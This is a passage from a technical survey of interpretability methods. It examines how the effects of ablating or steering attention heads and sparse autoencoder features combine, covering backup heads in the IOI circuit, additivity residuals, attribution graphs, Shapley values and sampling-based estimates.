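This only partly conflicts with Gong and colleagues' results, because they mostly report averages over the group. In their experiment, removing the name movers raised the average effect of ablating one backup from 0.046 to 0.102. In the table, the corresponding average rises from 0.056 to 0.189. Both sets of results show that the backups as a whole become more important, and both show a gain for head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in Gong and colleagues' experiment. It is still unresolved whether heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 compensate at all.

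#### The role of the ablation method

Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts with three unrelated names. A patched name mover still writes information about a name, but not one that helps choose between Mary and John. If some backups respond to the absence of any copied name, zero ablation would activate them, but patching might not.

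Rushing and Nanda's account of self-repair makes this plausible. They suggest that many heads can perform the same task, and that an early head may leave a signal that the task is done so that later heads do not repeat it. As evidence, they report that the backups start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Their account would explain a difference between zeroing and patching, but neither group tested it directly.

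Normalisation can explain only a small part of the growth that Gong and colleagues found. When they held normalisation fixed, the documented backup heads kept about 81% of their average growth in M. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because growth among the other heads fell.

Using replacement values other than zero also had little effect on the overall ranking. With average, resampled or random values, the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974. However, the resampled values came from any position in ordinary IOI prompts, not from the same position in a matched prompt with other names, so these tests do not reproduce the patching experiment. An AUC for eight heads can also remain high even if a few of them do not respond.

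The groups also measured different quantities. Wang and colleagues selected backups by their direct effects after the knockout, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects. A backup's direct effect in favour of "Mary" could grow without increasing its total effect if later heads cancelled the gain. Gong and colleagues' score measures changes across the whole vocabulary and is higher when effects grow in size. If the score used only the logit difference, head 11.2 would score negatively because its effect goes from −0.359 to 0.237, which is smaller in size, even though it has the largest positive interaction in the table.

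The ablation method could therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the published results do not show how much. Measuring all eight heads individually on the same prompts, with both zero ablation and matched patching, would separate the effect of the replacement value from that of the metric.

### Choosing which components to remove

Conditional co-ablation requires the analyst to supply the set of components to remove. In the IOI circuit, earlier research had already identified the name movers. Leaving relevant heads out of the set does less harm than including irrelevant ones. Removing just one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94, whereas adding four irrelevant heads to the three name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74.

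For an unknown behaviour, an analyst could remove each head in turn and scan the others for backups, which in GPT-2 small means measuring all 10,296 pairs. This would miss a backup that responds only when several heads are absent. Removing every set of three heads would require 487,344 separate scans.

Even with the right set, the scan measures only one additional ablation at a time. Adding the eight backups' effects, which average 0.102, to the name movers' 0.28 predicts a joint effect of 1.10. This is much closer to the measured 1.30 than the original sum of 0.67, but still too low, because the backups also compensate for one another once the name movers are gone.

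## Joint effects of sparse autoencoder features

Attention heads and MLP layers often do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers study finer components instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions, or features, for one place in a model and rewrites each activation there as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes a number zᵢ for each feature i, which is zero for most features on any given input. Its decoder multiplies each number by the feature's fixed direction dᵢ and adds the results:

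activation = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant + reconstruction error.

A researcher ablates feature i by subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activation. Because the decoder is linear, ablating features i and j together changes the activation by the sum of their separate changes. But their effects on the output may not add, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to the combined change, as with two attention heads in one layer. The effects are certain to add only if the rest of the model is affine over the activations involved.

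The effect of even a single feature usually depends on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly structured effects, though these were usually spread over several directions. Features involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt had mostly diffuse effects. This is expected of a feature that helps to copy a word, since the logit it raises depends on the word. Predicting a joint effect from single effects therefore requires measuring the single effects on the same prompts.

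### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how close the effects of features on one prompt are to additive. They take the 16 most active features at one layer and token position and choose a random subset S to keep. They subtract the contributions of the rest of the 16, leave everything else in the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and run the remaining layers. Let g(S) be the resulting score, such as a logit difference. Keeping all 16 features gives the model's ordinary output, and keeping none gives the output after ablating all 16 together.

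They then look for the additive function that comes closest to g:

a(S) = θ₀ + (sum of θᵢ over the features i in S).

The coefficients minimise the average squared error over subsets. In the main analysis, each feature has an independent 50% chance of being in S, so all 65,536 subsets count equally. A pairwise fit has an additional coefficient for every pair of features, which applies when S contains both. The SAE Additivity Residual of order r is the share of the variance that remains unexplained by the best fit with terms for up to r features:

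SARᵣ = (average squared error of the best order-r fit) / (variance of g).

SAR₁ is zero if and only if the effects are exactly additive. For example, suppose there are two features, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both.

| Features kept | Output | Best additive fit | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
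| A and B | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |

The average output is 1.25 and the variance is 1.1875. The best additive fit misses each output by 0.25, so its average squared error is 0.0625 and SAR₁ is 0.0625/1.1875, or about 0.053. An additive function therefore explains about 95% of the variance.

#### The residual as interaction energy

Ma and colleagues prove that the residual measures interactions and nothing else. If each feature has an independent probability p of being kept, and V is the variance of g, then

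SARᵣ = (1/V) · Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (average of Δ_B)²,

where the sum runs over all sets B of more than r features. Δ_B is the interaction among the features in B, an alternating sum of outputs like the one in the Möbius decomposition. It can depend on which other features are present, so the formula averages it over random choices of the others. With p = 1/2, each pair contributes one sixteenth of its squared average interaction. In the example, the only interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, and (1/16)/1.1875 again gives 0.053.

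Two features may reinforce each other when a third is present and interfere when it is absent, so that their average interaction is zero. The residual still reflects this, because an interaction that depends on a third feature is a three-way interaction, which the sum includes in its term for those three features.

#### The bound on ordering errors

The residual also limits how badly a fit can rank subsets. The ordering error measures this over random pairs of subsets. A pair contributes the squared difference between its two true outputs if the fit puts them in the wrong order or predicts a tie, and zero otherwise. The ordering error is the average contribution divided by 2V. Ma and colleagues prove that it is at most SARᵣ for the best order-r fit.

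If the predicted difference between two subsets is zero or has the wrong sign, the fit's error on that difference is at least as large as the true difference. The average squared true difference over misordered pairs is therefore at most the average squared error on differences, which is twice the variance of the fit's errors. Dividing by 2V proves the bound. The converse fails in the example, where the additive fit orders the four outputs correctly, so its ordering error is 0 although SAR₁ is 0.053.

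### Why a good additive fit is not a bound

In the example, the single effects predict a joint effect of 2 for adding both features, but the true value is 3. The additive fit gives the true value, 2.75 − (−0.25) = 3, because its coefficient for A is 1.5, the average of A's effect without B (1) and with B (2). Calculating that coefficient requires the output with both features present, which the single effects were supposed to predict. A small residual therefore shows that some additive function describes the outputs well, but its coefficients may differ from the measured single effects.

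The residual is also an average, so it can hide a large error on one subset. Suppose that ablating any set of the 16 features lowers the output by 1 per feature, except that ablating all 16 lowers it by 32, twice the sum of the single effects. This exception is only one subset in 65,536, so SAR₁ is about 0.001, and a random sample of 384 subsets would include it less than 1% of the time. In general, the error on one subset can be about 256 times the root-mean-square error, because 256 is the square root of 65,536.

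Random sampling also mostly draws medium-sized subsets. About 79% of the subsets keep between 6 and 10 of the 16 features. Single ablations, which keep 15, and the full joint ablation, which keeps none, are rarely drawn, so they have almost no influence on the residual.

### Additive and pairwise fits in language models

Ma and colleagues estimated the residual in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, usually by fitting the coefficients on 256 random subsets and testing them on 128 others. The median residual across prompts was above zero in every combination but often small. The main comparison covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, each at one fairly late layer, on six behaviours that included IOI and greater-than. In that comparison, the medians ranged from 0.015, for IOI in Mistral, to 0.082, for a choice between gendered pronouns in Llama.

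Features in earlier layers were usually less additive. For statements of fact in Mistral, SAR₁ was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24. It fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons, which is plausible because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a later layer. Smaller interventions were also usually more additive. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This fits the curvature bound. If the curvature were constant, halving the intervention would reduce a small residual to about a quarter of its original size.

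#### Comparison with rotated coordinates

Additivity also depends on how one divides an activation into components. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 feature contributions into 16 new ones that span the same subspace and have the same total. Removing all 16 therefore has the same joint effect in both cases, and only the division into parts differs. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median residual was lower for the SAE features than for the new contributions. The gap varied widely. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the new contributions, but for greater-than in the same model the medians were 0.065 and 0.066.

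Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the contributions. A rotation keeps the sum of their squared lengths constant but tends to make the lengths more equal, which increases the products of lengths in the curvature bound. Rotated contributions could therefore interact more even if the SAE's directions had no special role in the model.

#### Adding pairwise terms

Pairwise terms improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. The pairwise fit has 137 coefficients instead of 17. However, replacing the pairwise terms with the same number of random three-way terms gave worse rankings in every combination, so the extra flexibility does not explain the gain.

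Even a rank correlation near 1 leaves errors that could matter in practice. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the additive fit was wrong for 9% of the unseen subsets about whether ablation would raise or lower the score. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 5%.

Scores for individual features can help with choosing a set of features, which is easier than predicting the set's exact joint effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found that gradient estimates predicted the sign of the effect of ablating a single feature in 91–97% of cases. Ablating sets of features with large estimates also had larger effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by each feature's correlation with the behaviour.

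#### Combined steering directions

The additive fit was much worse for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They added 1,024 combinations of these directions, fitted the models on half of the combinations, and predicted Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions for the other half.

| Fit | Unexplained variance | Rank correlation | Ordering error |
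|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.5874 | 0.144 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.7790 | 0.061 |

Several differences from the ablation experiments could explain the poorer fit. Each direction enters at a different layer, so the changes do not simply add at one site. Accuracy also has thresholds that a logit difference lacks, because it changes only when the model's top answer to a question switches. Pairwise terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowered it in economics, engineering, law and mathematics, where the extra coefficients evidently did not help predict new combinations.

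### Features that cancel each other

A sum of single effects can match the joint effect even when the features interact strongly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activation values put most of the variance along one direction. Sparse autoencoders often reconstruct this direction from dozens of features that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel out. Ablating one of these features damages the output because the stray parts of the others are left uncancelled. Ablating many together removes many of the stray parts but also removes the main direction.

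Delisle and Tan measured the damage as the increase in the model's prediction loss, in nats per token. For the 50 most important features in Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared removing whole features with removing only one part of each.

| Part removed | Sum of 50 single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feature | 5.504 | 5.652 |
| Part along the main direction | 0.276 | 4.433 |
| Everything else | 5.072 | 1.982 |

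For whole features, the sum of the single effects is within 3% of the joint effect. But the parts along the main direction do 16 times as much damage together as the sum of their single effects, while the other parts do less than half as much. Single ablations therefore do damage mostly by breaking cancellation, while the joint ablation does damage mostly by removing the main direction. The totals match closely by coincidence, so the match need not hold for another group of features.

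### Three-way ablations in a single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated groups of three features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity profiles of about 100 million individual cells. Each of the eight groups contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven groups, the features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov ablated every combination of features within each group, using 200 cells per combination, and measured how features in the last layer changed. The comparison used the ratio

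|effect of A, B and C together| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|).

The average ratio was 0.59 for three features, compared with 0.74 for pairs. The analysis covered 5,000 cases, each of them one group's effect on one later feature. Of these, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% were additive and 0.14% (seven cases) were superadditive. The sum of the absolute single effects was therefore nearly always an upper limit on the joint effect in these groups.

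However, the ratio does not establish how much the features interact. It adds the absolute values of the individual effects, so effects of +1 and −1 that sum to zero give a ratio of 0. Purely additive effects can produce any ratio from 0 to 1, but not above 1. Kendiukhov also measures each effect as an average change divided by a standard deviation, and these standardised effects may not add even when the underlying changes do.

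Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as redundancy and concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several of these features at once. But redundant features form an OR gate, which is superadditive under ablation, while an AND gate with three inputs gives a ratio of 1/3. The results are therefore compatible with the gates that Kendiukhov rules out. They are also compatible with a chain, since the three features come from successive parts of the network and an early one may supply information to a later one.

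### Steering three features together

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report a joint effect that is almost absent when the same interventions are applied one at a time. They chose three features of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that are more active when the model answers introspective questions. The examples that activate these features most suggest that they concern philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. The intervention adds c times a feature's unit-length direction to the residual stream at every token, so a negative c suppresses the feature.

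With c = −500, suppressing any one feature left answers to everyday requests intact. Suppressing all three preserved the usual layout of some recipes and tyre-changing instructions but replaced ingredients and quantities with meaningless codes. With c = +500, the three features together introduced philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of answers to everyday requests, while the philosophy-of-mind feature alone never did.

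Even with matched coefficients, the joint push is larger than a single push, because three nearly perpendicular pushes of length 500 combine into one of about 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also tested single pushes of length 1,000, which change the length and direction of the residual stream by about as much as the joint push does. The table shows how many answers contained the meaningless codes.

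| Intervention | Answers with codes |
|---|---|
| All three features, c = −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy-of-mind feature alone, c = −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, c = −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, c = −500 each | 0 of 360 |

The joint rate is clearly higher than the rates for random directions and for other sets of three, so neither the size of the push nor the number of features explains it. The other sets did a different kind of damage, causing repetitive or broken text in 8% to 54% of answers. The comparison with a single larger push is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

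The stricter control also weakens the result for amplification. With c = +1,000, the philosophy-of-mind feature alone introduced the vocabulary into 55.6% of everyday answers, compared with 88.9% for the joint push, so most of the original contrast came from the size of the push. Two pushes of +500 along this one direction would each have no effect alone but a combined effect of 55.6 percentage points, so a coefficient-matched test would show a strong interaction between the feature and itself.

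Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were also mixed. Suppressing three features damaged 20.8% of everyday answers, while suppressing one at the same coefficient damaged none. However, a single push as large as the joint one damaged 12.5%, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the joint effect holds at matched coefficients on all three models they tested, including Gemma-2-2B-it, but only partly at matched sizes.

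### Why removing and adding can give opposite pictures

The same outputs can look subadditive or superadditive depending on whether a researcher starts with all the features present or with none. The table shows this for the earlier example and for two features that can replace each other.

| Output with none, A, B, both | Adding: A, B, both | Interaction | Removing: A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
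| 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | +1 | 2, 2, 3 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |

The sign of the interaction reverses, as it does between noising and denoising for parallel components. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind a chatbot's persona, prefers steering to ablation for a related reason. Ablation understates a feature's role when other features contribute to the same behaviour, whereas strongly adding that feature alone can produce the behaviour.

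Ablation removes only what a feature contributes on the current input, so ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Steering with a fixed coefficient, by contrast, pushes the activation by the same amount whether or not the feature is active. The three Qwen features were chosen because they are more active on introspective questions than on everyday requests, so subtracting 500 along their directions while the model writes a tomato soup recipe probably moves the activation well beyond the point where the features are absent. The resulting damage shows that the model is sensitive to this combined push, but not that it normally needs the three features to write a recipe.

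The Geneformer and Qwen results are therefore compatible. Kendiukhov removed naturally occurring contributions at three layers, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered strongly at one layer and counted outputs that crossed a threshold. A limit that holds for ablating a set of features does not carry over to steering with them.

### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to describe the model so that certain effects add by definition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reads the residual stream before an MLP layer and predicts the MLP's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads at one layer can contribute to the predicted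 outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a model whose most likely next token matches the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. To match the original exactly on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the prediction errors back as constants and freeze every attention pattern and normalisation denominator at its value on that prompt. Freezing these values makes attention and normalisation linear, because each head then copies a fixed weighted mixture of earlier positions and normalisation divides by a constant.

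In the resulting model, the total input to each feature is exactly the sum of the direct contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Each contribution is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight and forms one edge of the graph. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. A feature's activation equals its total input if that input exceeds the threshold and is zero otherwise.

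The threshold alone is enough to produce interactions downstream. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.8 from A and 0.7 from B, so its activation is 1.5. Removing either source leaves the input below the threshold, and the activation falls to 0. The joint effect is therefore 1.5, the same as each single effect, even though the contributions of A and B to the input add exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies this method to a diffusion model, states that the interactions between features are linear only while the set of active features stays the same. Edge weights can therefore predict the effect of a joint ablation only if the ablation leaves every relevant feature on the same side of its threshold.

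#### Effects that freezing leaves out

Freezing attention removes every effect that a feature has by changing where a head attends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in a graph with frozen attention are exact but do not include this influence. On the IOI task, such a graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" but not how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention, and it would miss the interactions that pass through this step.

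Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by perturbing the original model. They change the activations of a group of similar features, often to the negative of their normal values, and compare the resulting changes in later features and the output with those predicted from the graph. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe the results across prompts as generally in qualitative agreement with the graphs, with some deviations.

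These tests let the original MLPs after the patched layers respond, so they can reveal where the transcoder misrepresents the computation. They reveal less about attention, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns at their original values during the tests too. The researchers also fix the MLP outputs within the patched range of layers, so one changed feature cannot affect another inside that range. Testing for the omitted interactions would require the same perturbations with attention free to change. Detecting interactions between groups would also require perturbing two groups both separately and together.

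## Estimates and guarantees from sampled sets of components

When components have too many combinations to test them all, researchers usually test a random sample. They intervene on each sampled set, measure its joint effect, and use the results to estimate properties of the untested sets. For example, Ma and colleagues estimated how additive 16 features were from a few hundred random subsets instead of all 65,536.

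### Subset sampling

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used random sets to estimate single effects more cheaply. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, so patching each one alone would take 2.7 billion runs. In subset sampling, every run provides some information about every component:

1. Pick a random pair of prompts, and put each component into a set with a small probability p, independently of the others.
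2. Run the clean prompt with the whole set patched, and record the joint effect.
3. After many runs, estimate each component's effect as the average joint effect of the sets that contained it, minus the average for the sets that did not.

If effects add, the other components contribute equally to both averages, apart from sampling noise, so the difference between the averages is the component's individual effect. Otherwise, the estimate is biased. Kramár and colleagues prove that when only pairs interact, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others.

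The exact decomposition extends this to interactions of every order. Adding a component u to a set changes the joint effect by u's single effect plus its interactions with every group of components already in the set. A particular group of r components is in the set with probability pʳ, so the expected estimate is

e(u) + p · (sum of pairwise interactions with u) + p² · (sum of three-way interactions with u) + …

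This is the average marginal effect of u over random contexts. It approaches the single effect as p approaches zero. Kramár and colleagues set p to 0.01 or 0.03 because larger values consistently gave worse results. But a small p does not guarantee a small bias when there are many components. A set sampled at p = 0.01 from a million components contains about 10,000 of them. If one component had an average interaction of 0.0001 with each of the others, its interactions with the sampled set would add a bias of about 1.

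#### A bound on missed components

Kramár and colleagues also use subset sampling to check whether a faster method has missed anything important. An improved version of attribution patching provides a shortlist, for example the 1,024 components with the largest estimated effects. The researcher then patches random subsets of the rest and tests statistically, for each remaining component, whether the data rule out a single effect of size θ or more. The smallest θ ruled out for all of them, at 99% confidence for example, is an upper bound on the largest single effect that the shortlist missed. The test relies on effects being approximately additive.

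This bound does not limit joint effects. For an OR gate under noising, the expected estimate for each input at p = 0.01 is 0.01, so with enough samples the test would correctly show that each input has almost no effect alone.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

With p = 1/2, every context is equally likely, and the average marginal effect is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a component's marginal effect over every order in which a researcher could patch the components one by one. Drawing p at random between 0 and 1 before drawing each set gives the same average. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses the Shapley value to score neurons.

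An interaction among k components adds 1/2^(k−1) of its size to each member's Banzhaf value and 1/k of its size to each member's Shapley value. The table applies these fractions to the earlier example, in which A and B each have a single effect of 1, C has a single effect of 0, the interaction between A and B is +1, and the three-way interaction is +1.

| Component | Single effect | Subset sampling, p = 0.03 | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
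|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| B | 1 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.06 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

For instance, patching A has an effect of 1 when B and C are intact, 2 after patching B, 1 after patching C, and 3 after patching both. The average of these four effects is 1.75.

The Shapley values of all three components sum to their joint effect, 4, as they do by construction whatever the interactions are. The values for a smaller set need not sum to that set's joint effect. For example, the values for A and B sum to 3.67, but their joint effect is 3. These averages also do not identify the kind of interaction. Under noising, an AND gate, an OR gate, and an adder whose inputs contribute 0.5 each all have Banzhaf and Shapley values of 0.5 per input, even though patching one input alone has an effect of 1 in the AND gate, 0 in the OR gate and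 0.5 in the adder.

The term "additivity" can be confusing here because two papers use it for different properties, both of which hold even when components interact strongly. In *Neuron Shapley*, it means that if a metric is the sum of two others, a neuron's score is the sum of its scores on those two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. In that paper, additivity means that the three shares sum to the head's total.

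### What a random sample can certify

Random sampling can also give a guarantee about joint effects without assuming anything about interactions. Suppose a researcher predicts the joint effects of 300 random sets, for example by adding single effects, and no prediction is wrong by more than a chosen threshold. If the error exceeded the threshold for a fraction q of all sets, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^300, which is below 5% for any q above 0.0099. So, with 95% confidence, the error exceeds the threshold for fewer than about 1% of sets. In general, m draws with no errors above the threshold give an upper limit of about 3/m. Three such errors in 300 draws would raise the limit from 1% to about 2.6%.

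This calculation does not depend on the number of components, but with more components, 1% allows more exceptions. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit form about 10^14 sets of ten, so a trillion of these sets could still have errors above the threshold. The guarantee also does not limit how large those errors are.

More importantly, it does not cover a set chosen because its members share a function. A random set of 11 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contains all three name movers about once in 3,000 draws, so 300 draws have only about a 10% chance of including one. The chance of drawing exactly the three name movers and the eight backups is about 1 in 9 × 10^15. The effects of heads in random sets of 11 can therefore be roughly additive, as Gong and colleagues found, even though the joint effect of these particular 11 heads is almost twice the sum of their single effects.

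A researcher worried about a certain kind of set can sample from that kind instead. For example, 300 successful predictions for random sets that contain at least two name movers would give the same 1% limit for such sets. If the concern is one particular set, testing it directly is more informative than any number of random draws. If each draw uses a new random prompt, the 1% limit applies to combinations of a set and a prompt, so the failures could be concentrated in a few sets that fail on every prompt.

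### Predicting unseen sets

Measurements of sampled sets can also be used to fit a formula that predicts the effects of other sets. Even an additive formula normally requires at least as many measurements as there are components. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, needs fewer if most effects are close to zero. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* to find the heads that particular capabilities depend on, from a small number of evaluations with groups of heads set to zero. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing as few as five of these heads lowered performance on the relevant benchmark by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

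#### Mechanistic tomography

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes experiments of this kind as a system of equations,

y = Ax + w.

Each row of A records which components one intervention changes and by how much, y contains the measured effects, x contains the unknown effects of the components, and w is everything the linear prediction misses, including interactions. Because different sets of components involve different interactions, w depends on which sets the researcher chooses, unlike the noise in ordinary measurement problems, which does not depend on the design.

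Erramilli recommends starting with the simplest formula and testing it on interventions that weren't used to fit it. Sometimes a small correction is enough. In a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, the sum of gradient estimates explained 82% of the variance in the effects of unseen sets. Multiplying all the estimates by one fitted factor raised this to 96%, because most of the error came from the gradients overestimating the effects of large changes.

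A scale factor cannot represent an effect that appears only when two components change together, so the formula needs an additional term for each pair. In a simulation with 64 components, only four of the 2,080 possible single and pairwise terms were nonzero. Erramilli recovered these four from 64 to 72 measurements of sets, whereas testing every pair would have taken 2,016. So few measurements are enough only if interactions are sparse and the sets vary enough to distinguish them. If two components always appear together, more data from those sets cannot separate their single effects from their interaction.

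#### Group interactions in the IOI circuit

Erramilli applied this approach to the name movers, backups and negative name movers of the IOI circuit. Mean-ablating whole groups gave an average interaction, over eight types of prompt, of +1.83 logits between the name movers and the negative name movers, and +1.08 between the name movers and the backups. The interaction with the negative name movers was also the larger of the two under zero ablation.

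To test whether these interactions help predict the effects of partial ablations, Erramilli next measured 239 sets of these 13 heads on one sentence template and repeatedly fitted a formula to four fifths of them to predict the rest. The additive version of the formula gave each group its own response to the number of heads removed. The other versions added terms proportional to the product of the fractions removed from two groups.

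| Group interactions included | Variance explained | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 0.386 |
| Name movers and backups | 77.4% | 0.377 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 88.7% | 0.259 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 75.4% | 0.386 |
| All three | 90.7% | 0.236 |

Accounting for the interaction between name movers and backups improves the predictions only slightly, although the interaction exceeds one logit when both groups are removed completely. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, few of the sampled sets come close to removing both groups, even though Erramilli deliberately included more sets with at least two name movers.

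Pairwise terms are not always necessary. In another experiment, Erramilli steered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured how strongly it favoured refusing a request over complying. An additive formula explained 98.3% of the variance for unseen combinations, and adding terms for all 28 pairs did not detectably reduce the average error. Ma and colleagues' additive fit for steering was much worse, perhaps partly because they predicted accuracy, whereas the refusal measure is continuous.

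#### Searching for unknown interactions

Erramilli's IOI formula used groups known from earlier research. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, search for interactions without specifying them in advance. They measure the model's output for random sets of components, train gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to predict it, and convert the trees into a list of single effects and interactions. In their tests, about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full list.

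Most of these tests masked parts of the input, such as words, instead of changing internal components. The strongest interactions were usually hierarchical. If a group of inputs had a strong interaction, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member were also among the strongest. Decision trees suit this structure because they can find an important component first and then its partners. Butler and colleagues could therefore match the accuracy of an earlier method, SPEX, with about a tenth as many model runs.

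Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method works less well when interactions are not hierarchical. XOR over many bits is an extreme case. Each bit's average marginal effect is zero, as is the average interaction within every group smaller than the full set, so a tree has no useful first split.

Butler and colleagues also studied attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They set random groups of heads within three adjacent layers to zero, fitted a function to the model's accuracy, and used it to decide which heads to remove. The resulting models were more accurate than models pruned using an additive fit or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers. SAE features showed the opposite trend, but the two experiments used different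 components and metrics.

### Pinning downstream components

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, combine random sets with a way to stop backups from responding. They patch a set M and hold some downstream components W at their values from the starting run. They call the components in W witnesses, a term from the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event. In the example of Suzy and Billy, the witness is the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

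For noising, the pinned effect is the clean output minus the output with M patched and W held at its clean values. On the IOI task, pinning reversed the order of two groups:

| Group | Effect without pinning | Effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Pinning also changes what the experiment measures, from the effect of removing the components while the rest of the model responds freely to the effect of removing them while some later components cannot respond.

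The effect of ablating one component while another is pinned can be larger or smaller than the joint effect of ablating both, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the joint effect. In the earlier comparison of backups and erasers, P has a direct effect of 1, and a later component repairs 0.7 of it. Pinning the later component raises P's effect from 0.3 to 1. This equals the joint effect if the later component is a backup, but the joint effect is only 0.3 if it is an eraser. In a chain where A acts only through B, pinning B reduces A's effect to 0, although ablating both has an effect of 1.

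An analyst rarely knows which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over random choices of M and W and call the result a witness-integrated set effect. To score one component, they compare sets of the same size with and without it, since larger sets usually have larger effects. This comparison differs from the one in subset sampling because a set that contains the component has one fewer of the others. For example, if three components have additive effects of 1, 1 and 0, the third has a score of −1 when each set contains one component. The ranking is still correct in this additive case, but the score does not estimate the component's effect.

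### Learning which sets to test

Random sampling takes many runs for each component, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It gives every component an adjustable inclusion score and repeats these steps:

1. Draw several sets of a fixed size, favouring components with high scores, and choose any witnesses at random.
2. Patch each set and measure its joint effect.
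3. Use gradients to adjust the scores so that sets with large effects become more likely.

The sets shrink during training, by default from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and then 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets can include a component together with its backups, while small ones help distinguish between the members of a successful set. The final ranking is based on the gradients recorded during training.

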